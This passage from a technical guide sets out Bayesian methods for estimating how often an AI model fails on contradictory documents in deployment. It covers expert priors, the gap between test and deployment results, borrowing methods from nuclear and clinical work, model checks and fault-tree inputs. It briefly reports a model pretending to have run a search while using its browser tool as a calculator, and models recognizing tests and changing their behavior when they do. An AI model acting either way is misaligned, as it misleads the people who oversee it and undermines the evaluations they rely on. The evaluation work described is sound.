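| 1.5 | factor of 12 | 14 |

An expert who gives a standard deviation of 0.25 for the effect in deployment is claiming to know as much about it as 515 deployment trials per arm would reveal. Few experts on the effect of contradictory documents could defend that claim.

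### Model E in deployment

In the running example, the gap between tests and deployment adds to the uncertainty about how E differs from other models. Suppose the company has tested enough other models on staff questions to know the mean effect exactly, at 0.86. With τ at 0.5 and σ_T at 0.7, the test evidence about E in deployment still has a variance of 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74, which gives it a weight of 1.35. An expert who knows the company's documents thinks they will multiply E's odds of failure by 5 in deployment, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The expert's opinion has a weight of 2.04, or 60% of the combined weight.

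0.60 × 1.61 + 0.40 × 0.86 = 1.31

The odds ratio is 3.7, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 9.1. If E fails 3% of the time on consistent documents, it would fail about 10% of the time on contradictory ones, with a range from 4.5% to 22%.

With the company's existing trials on models A to D, the expert gets 64% of the weight and the odds ratio is 3.8. Testing an unlimited number of further models would lower the estimate only to 3.7. In an ordinary update without a transfer gap, the same tests would lower it to 2.4 and give the expert no weight.

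This works only if the expert's opinion is about E in deployment. An opinion about how models behave in tests is about μ, and test trials should replace it.

### How well simulator results carried over to reactors

So far 0.7 is an assumption. Nuclear engineers faced the same question about their simulators, and Groth and colleagues answered it by argument. Critics object that simulated accidents are harder than real ones. Groth's team replied that it was estimating the chance of an error given the performance shaping factors, not the overall chance, so a simulator can include more hard situations than real operation does without biasing the result. This amounts to setting σ_T to zero once the factors are recorded. The argument accounts for the mix of situations, but not for differences that no factor describes, such as a crew knowing that it is in a drill.

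Later, *A Framework to Integrate Human Reliability Data Obtained from Different Sources* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2022) compared records from expensive full-scope simulators in Korea, which replicate a real control room, with records from Rancor, a cheap and much simplified simulator developed at Idaho National Laboratory. The researchers scored the complexity of each step in the operating procedures. When the score rose from 4 to 5, the chance of an error rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 on the full-scope simulator and from about 0.2 to 0.6 on Rancor. These are odds ratios of 4 and 6, a gap of 0.4 on the log scale. The fitted curves for students and licensed operators using Rancor were nearly the same. The agreement was worse for errors of omission, where someone skips a step. All these figures come from fitted curves, and Rancor supplied only 187 data points.

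Baseline error rates carried over much less well. Park, Boring and colleagues (2022), in *A framework to collect human reliability analysis data for nuclear power plants*, had 20 students and 20 operators work through scenarios on Rancor and compared their error rates with records from full-scope simulators for the same types of task. The largest difference was on tasks where people had to keep adjusting a control as the plant responded. Students got these wrong in 22 of 44 attempts and operators in 15 of 43, compared with 9 of 556 on the full-scope simulators. The researchers put the difference at about sixtyfold, although their raw counts suggest about thirtyfold. The kinds of error also differed, with omissions outnumbering wrong actions by more than two to one in the full-scope records and wrong actions more common on Rancor.

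A more realistic simulator closed much of that gap. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, added results from the Compact Nuclear Simulator, which has more complicated systems and procedures than Rancor. On this simulator, students made wrong adjustments in 2 of 118 attempts and operators in none of 128, close to the full-scope rate of 1.6%. But when working out the overall state of the plant, students made 9 errors in 30 attempts, while operators made none in 30 and the full-scope records have one in 197. A company that tests a small, cheap model as a stand-in for the one it will deploy should expect a similar pattern, with good agreement on routine steps and poor agreement where the task needs judgment.

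The complexity result is the only one of these about an effect. An analyst can take it as weak evidence that effects transfer better than baselines, which is one reason to measure conditions by odds ratios.

### How far AI test results are from deployment

The best measurements for AI come from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations that users had with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted misbehavior in 20 categories. After the release, they counted again in real traffic. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting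 as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

Those are errors in baselines. The study also gives the predicted and actual change in each misbehavior rate from one model to its successor, which is closer to a condition effect. For example, the rate of hateful content rose 3.3-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, while the simulation predicted a 1.7-fold rise. Williams and colleagues list 27 such changes. On the log scale, the predicted and actual changes differ by 0.74 (root mean square), or by 0.56 without the extremism category, where one of the rates was about one in a million.

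This makes a σ_T of 0.7 look reasonable, but it could be too high or too low. Swapping the model is a different kind of change from switching on a condition. Some of the rates are based on only a few cases, so part of the 0.74 is counting noise and the true spread is smaller. On the other hand, Williams and colleagues started from real conversations, and a test suite of invented documents is probably further from deployment.

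In their analysis, the largest errors came far more from differences between the simulated and real software environments than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. A tester with limited time should probably reproduce the deployed scaffold before refining the questions.

Models can also recognize tests. A detector built on GPT-5.2 labeled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Recognizing a test can change a model's behavior a lot, as the prompt line about a benchmark did for Claude Fable 5.2 in peralice's experiment. This can bias the measured effect of a condition if the condition itself makes the test recognizable. For example, if planted contradictions look artificial, a model may be more careful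 in the condition-on arm, and the measured effect will be too small.

The gap may also be mostly in one direction. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, compared real requests to coding agents with the tasks in two standard benchmarks. In 88% of real requests, users did little more than state the problem, while only 7% of the benchmark tasks were that sparse. They then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks in the style of real users and ran seven models on both versions. Success rates fell for every model, by 4 to 8 percentage points and by 6.4 on average, which multiplies the odds of failure by 1.2 to 1.4. The effect was similar across models but differed between types of task. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 10.2 points on bug fixes and only 0.5 on requests for new features.

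When every model shifts the same way, it is wrong to assume the gap is centered on zero. The analyst can replace Normal(0, σ_T) with Normal(b, σ_T), where b is the expected shift. However, the shift in *RealSWE* is in the baseline, and nobody has shown that condition effects shift similarly.

Simulated users are another source of one-sided gaps. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people, who played the customers in 165 customer-service tasks where a language model normally plays them. The simulated users were too cooperative, volunteered complete information early and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. The agent succeeded more often with them. In the main comparison, its success rates with simulated users and with people differed by 9.6 to 22 points, averaged over levels of difficulty.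 Separate groups of people differed from each other by 8.1 points, so the best simulated users were nearly as close as another group of humans. Even so, a test of ambiguous requests that relies on simulated customers will probably understate the condition's effect, because those customers are rarely as vague as people.

Sometimes the test measures a different kind of failure. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) trained critics to predict from a coding agent's transcript whether its work would succeed, and scored them by the probability of ranking a success above a failure, where 0.5 is chance. Critics trained only on benchmark runs scored 0.48 at predicting whether developers merged the code and 0.45 at predicting whether the code survived. Critics trained with real outcomes scored 0.64 to 0.69. Similarly, if contradictory documents make a model fail a benchmark's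 automatic check, that may reveal little about whether staff would reject its answers. Adjusting σ_T cannot fix this mismatch, so the tester has to change the definition of failure.

Many analyses leave out the gap between test and deployment failure rates. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes a good case for running the same prompt many times, since models that look alike after a few runs can have very different failure rates. It then estimates deployment failures by multiplying the number of queries by the test failure rate, which it calls a first-order approximation that assumes fixed conditions. For a million queries and a test failure rate of 0.1%, the estimate is 1,000 failures. If the gap in failure rates had a spread of 0.7, the 90% range would be about 320 to 3,200, and more repeated runs would not narrow it.

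### Discounting methods from clinical trials

Medical statisticians have worked on the same problem for decades, usually because they have plenty of data on adults and very little on children. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (Wang, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) identifies 218 methods in 159 papers. Of these, 184 are Bayesian, and all but 20 of the Bayesian methods use the data to set how much to borrow from the source population. For AI error rates, test trials are the source data and deployment trials are the target data.

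The best-known method is the power prior. It raises the likelihood of the source data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1 before combining it with an initial prior:

prior for deployment ∝ (likelihood of test data)^a₀ × initial prior

For counts of failures, this is the same as multiplying every count by a₀. At a₀ = 0.01, 10,000 test trials count as 100. A fixed a₀ is a weakness in AI testing because it doesn't cap the weight of the test trials. At the same 0.01, a million trials would count as 10,000. To reproduce a σ_T of 0.7 at failure rates of 5% and 10%, a₀ would have to be 0.062 for 1,000 trials and 0.0065 for 10,000, so the analyst would have to change it with every new batch.

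The power a₀ can have its own prior, so that the data influence it. Its posterior should then move toward 1 if the deployment results agree with the test results and toward 0 if they clash. Wang and colleagues warn that unusual target data can by chance increase the borrowing from source data with similar quirks. A more basic obstacle for model E is that it has no deployment trials. An adaptive method needs target data to compare with the source data, so before deployment the discount is a judgment.

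A commensurate prior works differently. It centers the deployment effect on the test effect and puts a prior on the distance between them:

effect in deployment ~ Normal(effect in test, σ_T)

σ_T ~ its own prior, for example half-normal

This is the transfer spread from above with σ_T treated as unknown. The method is limited because no amount of test data shrinks σ_T. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026), a review of trials that borrow their control groups, notes that methods like this one often need many studies before they borrow the right amount. One comparison of test with deployment gives almost no information about the typical gap between them. For example, suppose the company knows E's test effect to be 0.86, and a small deployment trial gives 1.61 with a standard error of 0.57. That result is 91% as probable with a σ_T of 0 as with the best-fitting value, 97% as probable with 0.7,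 and 69% as probable with 1.5.

Robust mixture priors protect against an expert who is badly wrong. *Alternative prior specifications and extension to hybrid-controlled trials in Bayesian designs* (2026) writes the general form as

prior = w × informative part + (1 − w) × vague part

where w is the prior weight of the informative part. The data then update w. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) gives the formula:

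new w = w × m₁ / (w × m₁ + (1 − w) × m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities of the observed data under the informative and vague parts of the prior. The informative part loses weight if it predicted the data badly.

An analyst might combine an expert prior on the log odds ratio of 0.8 × Normal(1.61, 0.25) + 0.2 × Normal(0, 2) with trials that give an estimate of 0.86 and a standard error of 0.15. Under the informative first part of the prior, trial estimates would center on 1.61 with a standard deviation of 0.29, including trial noise. The actual estimate is 2.6 standard deviations from that center, so the informative part's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.52. The combined odds ratio is 2.6, compared with 2.9 using the informative part alone. The weight would have risen to 0.97 if the trials had given 1.5, and fallen almost to zero if they had given 0.2. Groth and colleagues suggested trying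 mixture priors in place of their own light-tailed one.

The width of the vague part needs to be chosen carefully because it affects the weight of the informative part. Widening the vague part's standard deviation from 2 to 20 would raise the informative part's weight to 0.91 on the same data, because a very wide distribution spreads its probability so thinly that it predicts nothing well. With a standard deviation of 1, the weight would be 0.42. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) examines how the prior weight w and the vague part's variance act together. *Externally Controlled Trials* calls the choice of w difficult in practice, and argues that a fixed w gives a prior with heavy tails but no real adjustment to how compatible the data are.

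The mixture prior treats any conflict between the expert and the data as evidence against the expert. If the 0.86 comes from test trials, the conflict may instead mean that the test differs from deployment, which may have been the expert's point. When the analyst adds a transfer spread σ_T of 0.7 to the standard error of 0.15, the result is no longer surprising, and the informative part's weight rises slightly, from 0.8 to 0.88. A mixture prior is therefore a sound way to let deployment trials overrule an expert, but the model must include the transfer spread before test trials can do so.

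### How strong the expert prior should be

The best argument for a strong prior is the cap on how much tests can tell us about deployment. If any number of tests can count for no more than ten deployment failures, an expert doesn't need to know very much to deserve equal weight. Experts can also know things about deployment that no test contains. The company's archivist may know that most contradictions in its documents are between an old policy and its replacement, both dated, which a model can sort out easily. Somebody on the help desk may know that staff ask about the very policies whose replacements are only half finished.

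The first argument against a strong prior is that the expert may be poorly calibrated. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, correcting for this would raise the standard deviation in the example for model E in deployment from 0.7 to 1.7. The expert's share would then drop from 60% to 21%, and the odds ratio from 3.7 to 2.8.

An analyst without an expert may borrow SPAR-H's multiplier of 5 for poor procedures, which describes people following bad instructions in a control room. Nobody has shown that contradictory documents affect language models to the same degree. Such multipliers can be far off even for people, as the Korean estimate for missing training suggested. A borrowed human multiplier should have a standard deviation of at least 1, and more if the two conditions match only loosely.

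A strong prior is also hard to correct. Deployment trials arrive slowly, and a prior with a standard deviation of 0.25 outweighs the data until the company has 515 trials per arm, compared with 66 for a standard deviation of 0.7. If the expert is wrong about E, the stronger prior could hide the problem for months.

Much of this dispute disappears if the analyst sets the expert's uncertainty and the transfer uncertainty, σ_T, separately. People who want strong priors often want to stop cheap trials from outweighing the expert, but a narrow prior is a poor way to do that. To keep 60% of the weight against the 10,000 test trials on E, the expert would need a standard deviation of 0.046, which means claiming to know the odds ratio to within 8%. With σ_T in the model, the expert can state a standard deviation of 0.7 and still keep a reasonable share of the weight.

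Separating the two works well in the arithmetic but has limits in practice, because without paired data from test and deployment, σ_T is itself an expert judgment, often from the same person. Its value also affects the result considerably. With everything else as in the example, raising σ_T from 0.35 to 1.4 raises the odds ratio for E from 3.3 to 4.4.

The errors of the expert and of the test evidence may also be correlated. An expert who formed an opinion by reading benchmark results has the same gap as the benchmarks, so asking experts about deployment only helps if they have seen some deployment. If the correlation is 0.5, the 90% interval for E widens from 1.5–9.1 to 1.4–12, which is easy to miss because the estimate only rises from 3.7 to 4.0.

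So the separation is right, and the expert's standard deviation should come from a record of how accurate such experts have been. Most experts on AI failures have no such record, and for them a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1 seems defensible for an effect in deployment. The analyst should then report the result for several values of σ_T. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) does this for a medical case, varying the strength of borrowing within one method and then repeating the analysis with the commensurate and mixture priors. If the company would deploy E at one of these values but not at another, it needs deployment data more than a better prior.

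### Where the next trials should go

The company can compare its options by how much each would reduce the uncertainty about E in deployment. The table leaves out the expert and keeps τ at 0.5 and σ_T at 0.7.

| What the company does | Variance for E in deployment | 90% range, either way |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the trials on A to D | 0.88 | factor of 4.7 |
| Unlimited further trials on A to D | 0.80 | factor of 4.4 |
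| Unlimited trials on unlimited other models | 0.74 | factor of 4.1 |
| Unlimited test trials on E | 0.49 | factor of 3.2 |
| 66 deployment trials per arm on E | 0.31 | factor of 2.5 |

Sixty-six real trials per arm beat anything the company could do in the test environment. They would yield only about three failures with the condition off and seven with it on, so the normal approximation behind these figures is crude. The order of the rows doesn't depend on it, though.

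Test trials are still a good way to start, because they are cheap and the first few carry nearly as much information as real ones. Their value then falls quickly. After n test trials per arm on E, one more is worth

(66 / (66 + n))²

deployment trials. This is a quarter after 66 trials, a sixteenth after 200, and about 1/260 after 1,000. If a deployment trial costs c times as much as a test trial, the company should switch once n reaches 66 × (√c − 1). Suppose a test trial with an automatic check costs 40 cents, while a real staff question that an expert grades costs $10. Then c is 25, and the company should stop testing after about 260 trials per arm. If the ratio is 100, it should stop after about 590. Developers who run tens of thousands of trials on one model and one task are well past this point, unless they believe that σ_T is very small.

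The formula assumes no gap between a deployment trial and real use, so the trial has to resemble real use closely. It should use questions from staff, the documents the search tool returns, the deployed scaffold, and the company's own definition of failure. Comparing logged requests that have contradictory documents with those that don't would be misleading, because contradictions are probably more common on difficult topics. It is better to take the real requests with contradictions, make a second version of each with the contradiction resolved, and run E on both, so that only the condition changes.

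Existing logs from an older model are also worth using. In the GPT-5.4 forecasts, assuming each misbehavior rate would stay the same as under the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation did better mainly for rates that changed by at least half.

Trials on more models and tasks make sense when the company will use the estimate many times. A developer that supplies dozens of customers wants good estimates of μ and τ, which improve with each new model or task but not with repeats of old items. Such trials are also the better choice when all models share the same gap between test and deployment, for instance because the test documents are easier to reconcile than real ones. If model B is already in use, deployment trials on B would then also measure the gap for E, and the company could correct E's test result before releasing E.

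Paired measurements are the only way to replace the judgment about σ_T with data. For each pair, the developer measures one condition's effect on one model in the test and again in deployment, and records the difference. About 14 precise pairs would be enough to estimate σ_T to within roughly 20%. Each pair can involve a different condition, so a developer could collect them from systems it already runs.

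## Checking the pooled estimate and passing it to a risk model

A hierarchical model returns an estimate even when its assumptions are badly wrong. The analyst can catch many errors by simulating data from the priors alone, simulating data from the fitted model, predicting each AI model's results from those of the others, and refitting under different priors, in that order. Luettgau and colleagues include both kinds of simulation in an eight-step workflow, in which the analyst returns to an earlier step when the results look wrong.

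### Simulating data from the priors and from the fit

Before counting any trials, the analyst can draw baselines, a mean effect and a spread from their priors and use them to simulate failure counts. The priors fail this check if the simulated counts are implausible. The wide default priors from Günhan and colleagues fail it. With a Normal(0, 10) prior on the baseline, about two thirds of the simulated models fail less than 1% or more than 99% of the time on consistent documents. With a Normal(0, 2.82) prior on μ, contradictory documents change the average odds of failure more than tenfold in 41% of the simulations. A Normal(−3, 1) prior on the baseline is more sensible, since it puts 90% of models' failure rates between about 1% and 20%. The default priors do little harm in the running example, where the counts outweigh them, but they matter when an arm has one failure or none.

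After fitting the model, the analyst runs a posterior predictive check by drawing parameters from the posterior, generating new counts and comparing them with the real ones. Suppose model A's 200 trials with contradictory documents were ten runs on each of 20 questions. Under a binomial model, the 12 failures should be spread over about nine questions. If they all came from two questions, the runs are not independent and the analyst needs a beta-binomial. Luettgau and colleagues saw this pattern in their GAIA data, where agents either passed every attempt or failed every attempt on most tasks.

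The posterior predictive check is too lenient when testing whether the cells' effects come from one bell curve, because it compares the data with a model already fitted to them. Bayarri and Castellanos (2007), in *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, simulated five groups, one of them from a population with a much higher mean. The group averages were 0.01, 0.64, 1.56, 1.98 and 6.96. The posterior predictive check gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning the fitted model would produce a largest average at least that high 41% of the time. A check that avoids using the data twice gave 0.01. *Rejoinder* (2008), their reply to commentators, explains that fitting a wrong model pulls its parameters toward the odd data, which then look less unusual.

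Model F, the invented outlier with an odds ratio of 42, shows the size of the problem. If the analyst fits all five models with τ at 0.5 and simulates new trials for F from its own pooled effect, F's observed result is 1.9 standard deviations from the prediction. *Comment* (2008), a reply to Bayarri and Castellanos, recommends redrawing the group effects from the fitted population when checking this level of the model. Doing so raises the distance to 2.6 standard deviations, and leaving F out of the fit raises it to 3.0.

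### Predicting each model from the others

Leaving out one model at a time is also the check that best matches the company's problem, because there is no data on model E. The analyst removes a model, refits the rest, predicts the removed model's result and compares the prediction with the actual result. The table uses the normal shortcut with τ set to 0.5. The distance is the gap between the removed model's observed and predicted log odds ratios, in standard deviations of the prediction.

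| Model left out | Pooled odds ratio from the other three | Its own odds ratio | Distance from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 3.1 | +0.4 |
| B | 2.6 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| C | 1.9 | 7.5 | +1.4 |
| D | 3.0 | 1.3 | −1.1 |

Without model C, the pooled odds ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.9. On the log scale, C's own result is 2.01 and its prediction is 0.64. The variance of the prediction is the sum of three parts:

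0.58 (noise in C's trials) + 0.25 (τ²) + 0.16 (uncertainty about the average) = 0.99

The gap of 1.37 is therefore 1.4 standard deviations. C is high but not surprising, since at least one of four models would be this far out in about half of all such datasets even if the hierarchical model were correct. The gap is 1.7 standard deviations if τ is 0 and 1.0 if τ is 1.

That doesn't show that C behaves like the other models. To fall more than the usual threshold of 1.96 standard deviations from their prediction, C's trials would have to give an odds ratio above 13. If C's true odds ratio were 7.5, four times what the other models predict, its trials would give a result that high only about 22% of the time. More trials on C would help, because noise in its own trials is the largest part of the variance. If unlimited trials confirmed an odds ratio of 7.5, C would be 2.1 standard deviations from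 the prediction.

More models would also help, though slowly. Bayarri and Castellanos generated 1,000 datasets from each of three skewed populations and tested whether their best check would reject the bell curve at the 5% level. It rejected the curve in 8% to 22% of the datasets with five groups, and in 20% to 42% with ten. The posterior predictive check almost never rejected it.

Standard software often leaves out single observations instead of whole groups. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes predicting a new observation in a known group from predicting an entirely new group. It also shows that the usual shortcut, which reweights the existing posterior draws instead of refitting, often fails for whole groups because the draws for the left-out group's effect have already adapted to its data. The shortcut can fail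 even for single observations if the groups are small. In one comparison in *Partial pooling predicts cross-validation reliability* (Bindoff, 2026), the shortcut favored the more complex of two models by 4.9 standard errors, while exact refits put the difference at 1.0. With four groups, or even forty, the analyst can usually just refit. For larger problems, *Fast and accurate Bayesian model criticism and conflict diagnostics using R-INLA* (Ferkingstad, Held and Rue, 2017) offers a fast group-level check.

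Refitting while leaving out one model at a time also shows how much the pooled result depends on any single model. When Hardy and colleagues did this with their 54 language models, the share of variance due to models stayed between 2.8% and 3.6%. They point out that this stability doesn't show that they could predict results for an unseen model, which would also have to be exchangeable with the others.

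### How pooling can hide a dangerous model

Partial pooling reduces the average error over all the cells, but it can badly understate the effect in the worst cell. Model C failed 7% of its trials with contradictory documents, but applying its pooled odds ratio of 3.3 to its 1% baseline gives a failure rate of only 3.3%. If C's true rate is 7%, the analysis understates the risk by about half for the model that most needs attention. Even with 1,000 trials per arm at the same rates, C's pooled odds ratio would be only 5.5.

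Outliers can also make each other harder to detect. Suppose the company tested two models like F. If the analyst leaves one out and re-estimates τ from the remaining five models, the other is still in the fit and raises τ to 1.1. The model left out is then only 1.6 standard deviations from its prediction. A half-normal prior on τ limits this effect, as does leaving out suspicious models in pairs.

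Heavy-tailed effects only partly help when one group is far from the rest. In *Comment*, another reply to Bayarri and Castellanos, Larsen and Lu (2007) studied five groups, one with an average almost three times those of the others. The ordinary check of the group level gave that group a p-value of 0.40, but leaving the group out of the fit gave 0.007. Using Student-t distributions instead of normal ones raised the second p-value only to 0.022, so the group still didn't fit. Larsen and Lu suggest giving such a group its own mean or a larger variance.

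Reporting the raw and pooled odds ratios side by side is easy and lets a reader see that C's own trials gave 7.5. The company can also act on an upper percentile of the pooled estimate instead of the median. For C, the 95th percentile is 7.5, the same as its raw result. An upper percentile isn't enough for a real outlier like F. F's 95th percentile is 17, which implies a failure rate of 15% from its 1% baseline, but F actually failed 30% of the time. When a cell's raw failure rate is above the company's limit and rests on dozens of failures, the company should treat that model as failing, whatever the pooled estimate is.

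### Refitting under three priors

The analyst then refits with a vague prior, the expert's prior and a sceptical prior, under which the condition probably has little effect. The analyst keeps τ at 0.5 and calculates model E's failure rates by assuming that it fails 2% of the time on consistent documents.

| Prior on the mean effect | Median odds ratio for E | 90% interval | Failure rate on contradictory documents | Chance of a rate above 10% |
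|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, Normal(0, 0.5) | 1.7 | 0.67 to 4.5 | 1.4% to 8.5% | 3% |
| Vague, Normal(0, 2.82) | 2.3 | 0.84 to 6.5 | 1.7% to 12% | 9% |
| Expert, Normal(1.61, 0.5) | 3.1 | 1.2 to 8.0 | 2.4% to 14% | 16% |

The check fails if the decision changes from row to row. If the company wants to be 95% sure that E fails less than 10% of the time, E meets that standard under the sceptical prior but not under the other two. Someone then has to justify the choice of prior, or the company has to run more trials.

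The sceptical prior is cautious in a drug trial because it guards against overrating a benefit, but here it is lenient because it assumes that the condition does little harm. So it should never be the only reason for approving a model.

### Conflict between the expert and the data

Averaging makes sense only if the expert and the trials could both be right. To test this, the analyst can estimate the same quantity separately from each source and compare the results. Yang, Nott and Presanis (2025), in *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*, describe a general version called node-splitting, which can compare any two parts of a model. Applied to model C, it repeats the leave-one-out check and gives a p-value of 0.17. For the mean effect, the trials give 0.86 with a standard error of 0.37, and the expert gives 1.61 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference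 is 1.2 times its standard deviation, which gives a p-value of 0.23, so there is no sign of conflict.

If the expert had said 20 instead of 5, that estimate would be 3.4 standard deviations from the trials' estimate. The combined odds ratio would then be 5.0, which is outside both the trials' 90% interval (1.3 to 4.3) and the expert's (8.8 to 46). Combining two normal distributions always gives an estimate between their means, however far apart they are. A mixture prior avoids this false compromise, as long as the model includes the transfer spread.

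Power-scaling is another way to detect conflict between the prior and the data. In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) raise the prior to a power slightly above or below 1, which strengthens or weakens it, and measure how far the posterior moves. They then do the same to the likelihood. If the posterior is sensitive to both, the prior and the data probably conflict. If it is sensitive only to the prior, the data are weak relative to the prior. Their threshold for sensitivity corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations in the posterior mean when the power doubles.

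In the running example, doubling the weight of the expert's prior moves the mean effect by 0.43 standard deviations, while doubling every model's trials moves it by only 0.07. More trials on models A to D change the estimate little because having only four models limits what the company can learn about the average. Kallioinen and colleagues warn that power-scaling the likelihood of a hierarchical model is like adding observations within each group, not adding groups. They advise scaling only the top-level priors, here those on μ and τ.

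A conflict can come from a prior that nobody meant to be strong. Kallioinen and colleagues give an example in which body fat is predicted from 13 measurements, with a Normal(0, 1) prior on every coefficient. Wrist size varies much less than waist size, so its coefficient has to be larger in magnitude, and the prior pulled it from −1.86 to −1.45. An analyst would make the same mistake by giving the effect of "1,000 extra tokens" the same prior as the effect of "ten times as many tokens". Kallioinen and colleagues advise against adjusting priors until the warnings disappear. If the expert's prior was deliberate, the analyst should keep it and report the conflict.

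### How much of the answer comes from the expert

The expert's prior had a weight of 4 and the four models' trials had a combined weight of 7.34, so the prior supplies 35% of the estimate of the mean effect. The prior counts for slightly more than two of the four tested models. A manager may find that comparison easier to judge than the equivalent 129 trials per arm.

The expert's share of the estimate differs between cells. Bindoff uses the pooling factor, which is one minus the weight that a cell's estimate puts on its own data. The pooling factor is 0.40 for model B, 0.70 for model C and 1 for the untested model E. Multiplying it by the expert's 35% gives shares of 14% for B, 25% for C and 35% for E.

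### What the risk model needs

A fault tree is a diagram that combines the failure probabilities of a system's parts into the probability that the whole system fails. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Both are about the model the company will deploy, so both should use the predictive distribution for model E on staff questions, not the distribution of the mean effect.

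If E fails 2% of the time on consistent documents, its odds of failure are 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. The 90% interval for E's odds ratio, without the expert, is 0.85 to 6.6.

0.0204 × 0.85 = 0.0173, a failure rate of 1.7%

0.0204 × 6.6 = 0.135, a failure rate of 12%

The analyst should therefore pass the risk model a range of about 1.7% to 12%, with a median of 4.6%. The interval for the mean effect would have given 2.6% to 8.1%, with an upper limit about a third too low.

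The 2% is usually an estimate too. If it comes from 4 failures in 200 trials, the range widens to 1.3–15%. Adding a transfer spread of 0.7 widens it further, to 0.8–22%.

It is better to give a fault tree the whole distribution of E's failure rate, as a few thousand simulated values. If the fault tree accepts only one number per part, that number should be the mean, 5.4%, because the long upper tail adds to the expected number of failures and the median doesn't reflect this. Each simulation run should draw one odds ratio for E and use it everywhere E appears. Suppose a second copy of E checks the first one's answers and the system fails only if both copies do. Squaring the mean gives 0.29%, but averaging the squared failure rate over the distribution gives 0.40%, because if E is worse than expected, both copies are. Even 0.40% is optimistic, since two copies of one model tend to make the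 same mistakes on the same questions.

The fault tree must also include how often the condition occurs. If 10% of staff questions retrieve contradictory documents, E's overall failure rate is between 2.0% and 3.0%.

Along with the distribution, the analyst should report:

- the raw failure counts for every cell, next to the pooled estimates
- the model versions, the scaffold, and the definitions of the condition and of failure
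- the priors, who supplied them, and which results those people had already seen
- the expert's share of the estimate, and the results under all three priors
- each model's distance from its leave-one-out prediction
- the baseline and the transfer spread behind the final range

### When a new model version calls for a refit

The company should treat a new version of E as an untested model, because versions of the same model can respond very differently, as the two versions of Claude Fable did in peralice's experiment. It should also run new trials when the scaffold changes, though the results of Ríos-García and colleagues suggest that testing a new base model is more urgent.

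The predictive distribution from the existing pool is the starting point for the new version, and a short test updates it. The test result will rarely conflict with the pool. For example, if the new version fails 4 of 200 trials on consistent documents, anything from about 3 to 33 failures on contradictory ones would be within the 90% prediction. If the result falls outside that range, the new version may not belong in the pool, and the analyst should look for the reason before refitting.

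Even an unsurprising result is worth adding when the pool is small, since removing C alone changed the average from 2.4 to 1.9. In a pool of 50 models, one more will hardly matter, so the analyst can refit every few months. A change in the definition of failure or in the monitor that detects it requires a refit for a pool of any size, because the old and new counts measure different things. Several versions of one model should share a family term in the refit, or the developer that releases most often will dominate the average.
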